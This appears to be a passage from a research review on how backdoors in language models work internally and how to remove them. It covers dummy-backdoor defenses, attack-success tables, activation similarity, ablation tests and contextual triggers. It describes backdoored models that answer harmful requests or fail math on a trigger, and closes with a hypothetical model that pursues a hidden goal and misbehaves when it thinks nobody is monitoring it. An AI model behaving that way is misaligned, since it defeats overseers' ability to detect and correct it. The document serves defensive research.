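In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) took a model with an unknown backdoor, planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, and then trained the model to respond safely to that trigger. In the main experiments, both backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison method trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger.

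| Unknown trigger | Before defense | After ordinary refusal training | After removing the dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The dummy trigger was the inserted word "BadMagic", but the effect carried over to triggers with no fixed words. Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the reduction for the sentence-structure trigger but very little for the Shakespearean one. A stricter control would skip planting the dummy backdoor and train the model on harmful requests containing "BadMagic" paired with refusals. This would show whether the shared mechanism matters or whether the model just learns to refuse requests that look unusual.

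The method also worked when both backdoors made the model get math problems wrong. In Llama, accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, which refusal training can't explain.

Removing one backdoor mostly failed to remove another when their payloads differed. Removing a dummy backdoor that inserts an insult changed the success rate of an unknown harmful-answer backdoor from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama, from 82.8% to 48.5% in a Qwen model and from 82.8% to 83.8% in a Mistral model. Both triggers were inserted strings, so if the models had learned to ignore such strings in general, the removal would have transferred better. The successes and failures together suggest that backdoors with the same payload share some computation after the model recognizes the trigger.

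Activation measurements support the same conclusion. Iwahana and colleagues computed the mean shift in activations that each trigger causes at the last token (the usual difference of means) and compared the shifts of different triggers. The cosine similarity varied in the early layers and rose in the middle layers. From there on, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style.

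The shifts could be similar merely because the upcoming answers are similar, so the researchers ran two small checks. On four prompts where the two triggers led to clearly different answers, the shifts were still similar. On 16 prompts, they also used an optimized suffix that gets harmful answers from a model without a backdoor trigger. The answers were closely matched, but the suffix's shift resembled the backdoors' shifts less than those shifts resembled each other. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results make it unlikely that the upcoming answers explain all of the similarity.

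*Backdoor Collapse* also reports that when a defender plants known backdoors in a compromised model, their representations cluster with those of the unknown backdoors, and that retraining then reduces the average attack success rate to 4.41%. Planting the new backdoors may cause this clustering, so the result isn't direct evidence that the original backdoors already shared a mechanism.

Retraining changes weights throughout the model, so these results don't show where the shared part is. Ablation could locate it if an experimenter estimated a direction from the dummy trigger at each layer, deleted it, and measured the success rate of the other backdoor. If deletion works only from the middle layers onward, the two backdoors probably converge there. Deletion may also work only in part, because when the two triggers' directions have a cosine of 0.6 to 0.8, deleting one still leaves 60% to 80%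 of the length of the other trigger's mean shift.

### Interpreting four common results

The table applies the same reasoning to likely experimental results. Each conclusion assumes that the edit passed the tests for general damage.

| Result | What it supports | Other explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked early only.** Editing early layers stops the payload, but editing later ones does not. | The payload depends on the removed signal while it is in the early layers. | The signal later moves to another direction or position. The early edit may also have destroyed the trigger's tokens before recognition. | Estimate a new direction at each later layer and edit every position. |
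| **Blocked everywhere.** The edit works at every layer, as at the last position in Gaperon-8B. | Something the payload needs passes through the site at every depth. | A whole-activation edit removes other information too, and every answer may have to pass through that position. | Delete one direction at a time, then move that component between prompts. |
| **Detected but not blocked.** A feature identifies triggered prompts, but ablating it changes little, as with Antoun and colleagues' attention and MLP features. | Information about the trigger is present at the site. | The feature may be a by-product, one of several copies, or a signal that later layers restore. | Ablate it together with other candidates, and check which later components respond. |
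| **Suppressed but not inducible.** Ablation stops the payload, but adding the feature to clean prompts does not produce it, as with German in Gaperon-8B. | The payload needs the feature on triggered prompts. Adding it at the tested strength is not enough. | The push may be too weak or need another signal, or the ablation may have removed the ability to produce the payload. | Add the full difference between triggered and clean activations, and ask the edited model for the payload directly. |

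None of these results identifies the layer that selects the payload. The first comes closest, if ablating the new directions at later layers also blocks the payload. That would show that the signal changes form between the two sites, as it should if the payload is selected there, but a signal's direction can also change during transmission.

### Contextual triggers and hidden goals

Most of the detailed evidence comes from fixed phrases, and some of it depends on where the researchers placed them. Kulumba and colleagues put the Latin phrase at the end of the prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the phrase's last token. If the phrase came earlier, attention would have to carry the signal to the end of the prompt, and there might not be a single-position bottleneck. A contextual trigger, such as a coding question in a prompt that mentions 2024, has no final token at which the model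 must assemble it.

The processing after recognition may generalize better. Triggers based on Shakespearean style or unusual sentence structure also have no single token to edit, yet from the middle layers onward their activation shifts resembled those of inserted strings with the same payload. The signal in the sleeper-agent probes was also clearest in the middle of the network. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start an ablation for a contextual trigger, though recognition is probably spread over more positions than in Gaperon-8B.

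Antoun and colleagues expect the roles they found, such as detecting the trigger and carrying its effect, to transfer to other backdoors more readily than the particular layers or features. Even the transfer of roles is uncertain for harmful payloads, because safety training normally suppresses harmful answers, whereas Gaperon routinely continues text in French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way or need dedicated ones.

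A hidden goal that a model acquired during training would be even harder to study. Without a trigger to add or remove, the experimenter could not build matched prompts, and because the behavior could vary between situations, there would be no fixed payload to count. The model might also choose its behavior repeatedly, each time it reasons about what to do next.

An ablation could appear to succeed while leaving the goal in place. Suppose a model misbehaves when the prompt suggests that nobody is monitoring it. Ablating the direction for "unmonitored" would stop the misbehavior because the model would no longer recognize the opportunity, but it might still act on the same goal when a different cue appeared. To test for this, an experimenter could estimate the direction from some cues and measure the behavior on different ones.
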